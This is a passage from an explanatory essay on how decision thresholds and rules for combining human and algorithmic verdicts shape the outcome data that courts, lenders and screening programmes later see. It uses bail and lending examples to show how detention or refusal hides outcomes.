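These problems also affect tests of whether a human and an AI complement each other. If caseworkers and a model both rely on past referrals, they will share errors about families whom nobody reports, and scoring them against new referrals will hide those errors. A separate source, such as hospital records of injuries or confidential surveys, would at least show how far referrals can be trusted as an outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests stating explicitly how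 harmful both the final outcomes and the decisions themselves are, so that detention counts as a harm even when nobody can tell whether it was needed.

### How the threshold changes the evidence

Changing the threshold changes which outcomes an institution will see later. Suppose the judge in the first example becomes stricter and detains the 100 people in the second row. Missed hearings fall from 90 among 700 released defendants (13%) to 60 among 600 (10%), which looks like an improvement, but the court has also detained 70 people who would have turned up. Its new records can't show that they would have done so, because they were not released.

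A lender that tightens its threshold has the same problem. Its default rate falls whether or not the change was sensible, and it stops getting data on the applicants it now refuses. If they become safer borrowers, perhaps because the economy improves, the lender won't notice. Loosening the threshold, by contrast, produces the evidence needed to judge the change. It therefore makes sense to tighten in small steps and keep approving a random share of the applicants between the old threshold and the new one. If the new threshold would exclude 1,000 more applicants a year, approving one in ten of them would still provide 100 outcomes.

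The rule for combining two verdicts has a similar effect. If the court in the example detained people only when the judge and the algorithm both recommended it, it would release everybody they disagree about. It would then see the outcomes for all 200 disagreements and could work out which of the two was right more often. If one recommendation were enough to detain someone, the court would see none of these outcomes. In breast screening and child protection the effect is reversed, and the either-positive rule reveals the outcomes of disagreements. An institution that doesn't yet know whether its people or its AI are more accurate could use the more revealing rule for a limited period, in cases where a mistake would do little harm.
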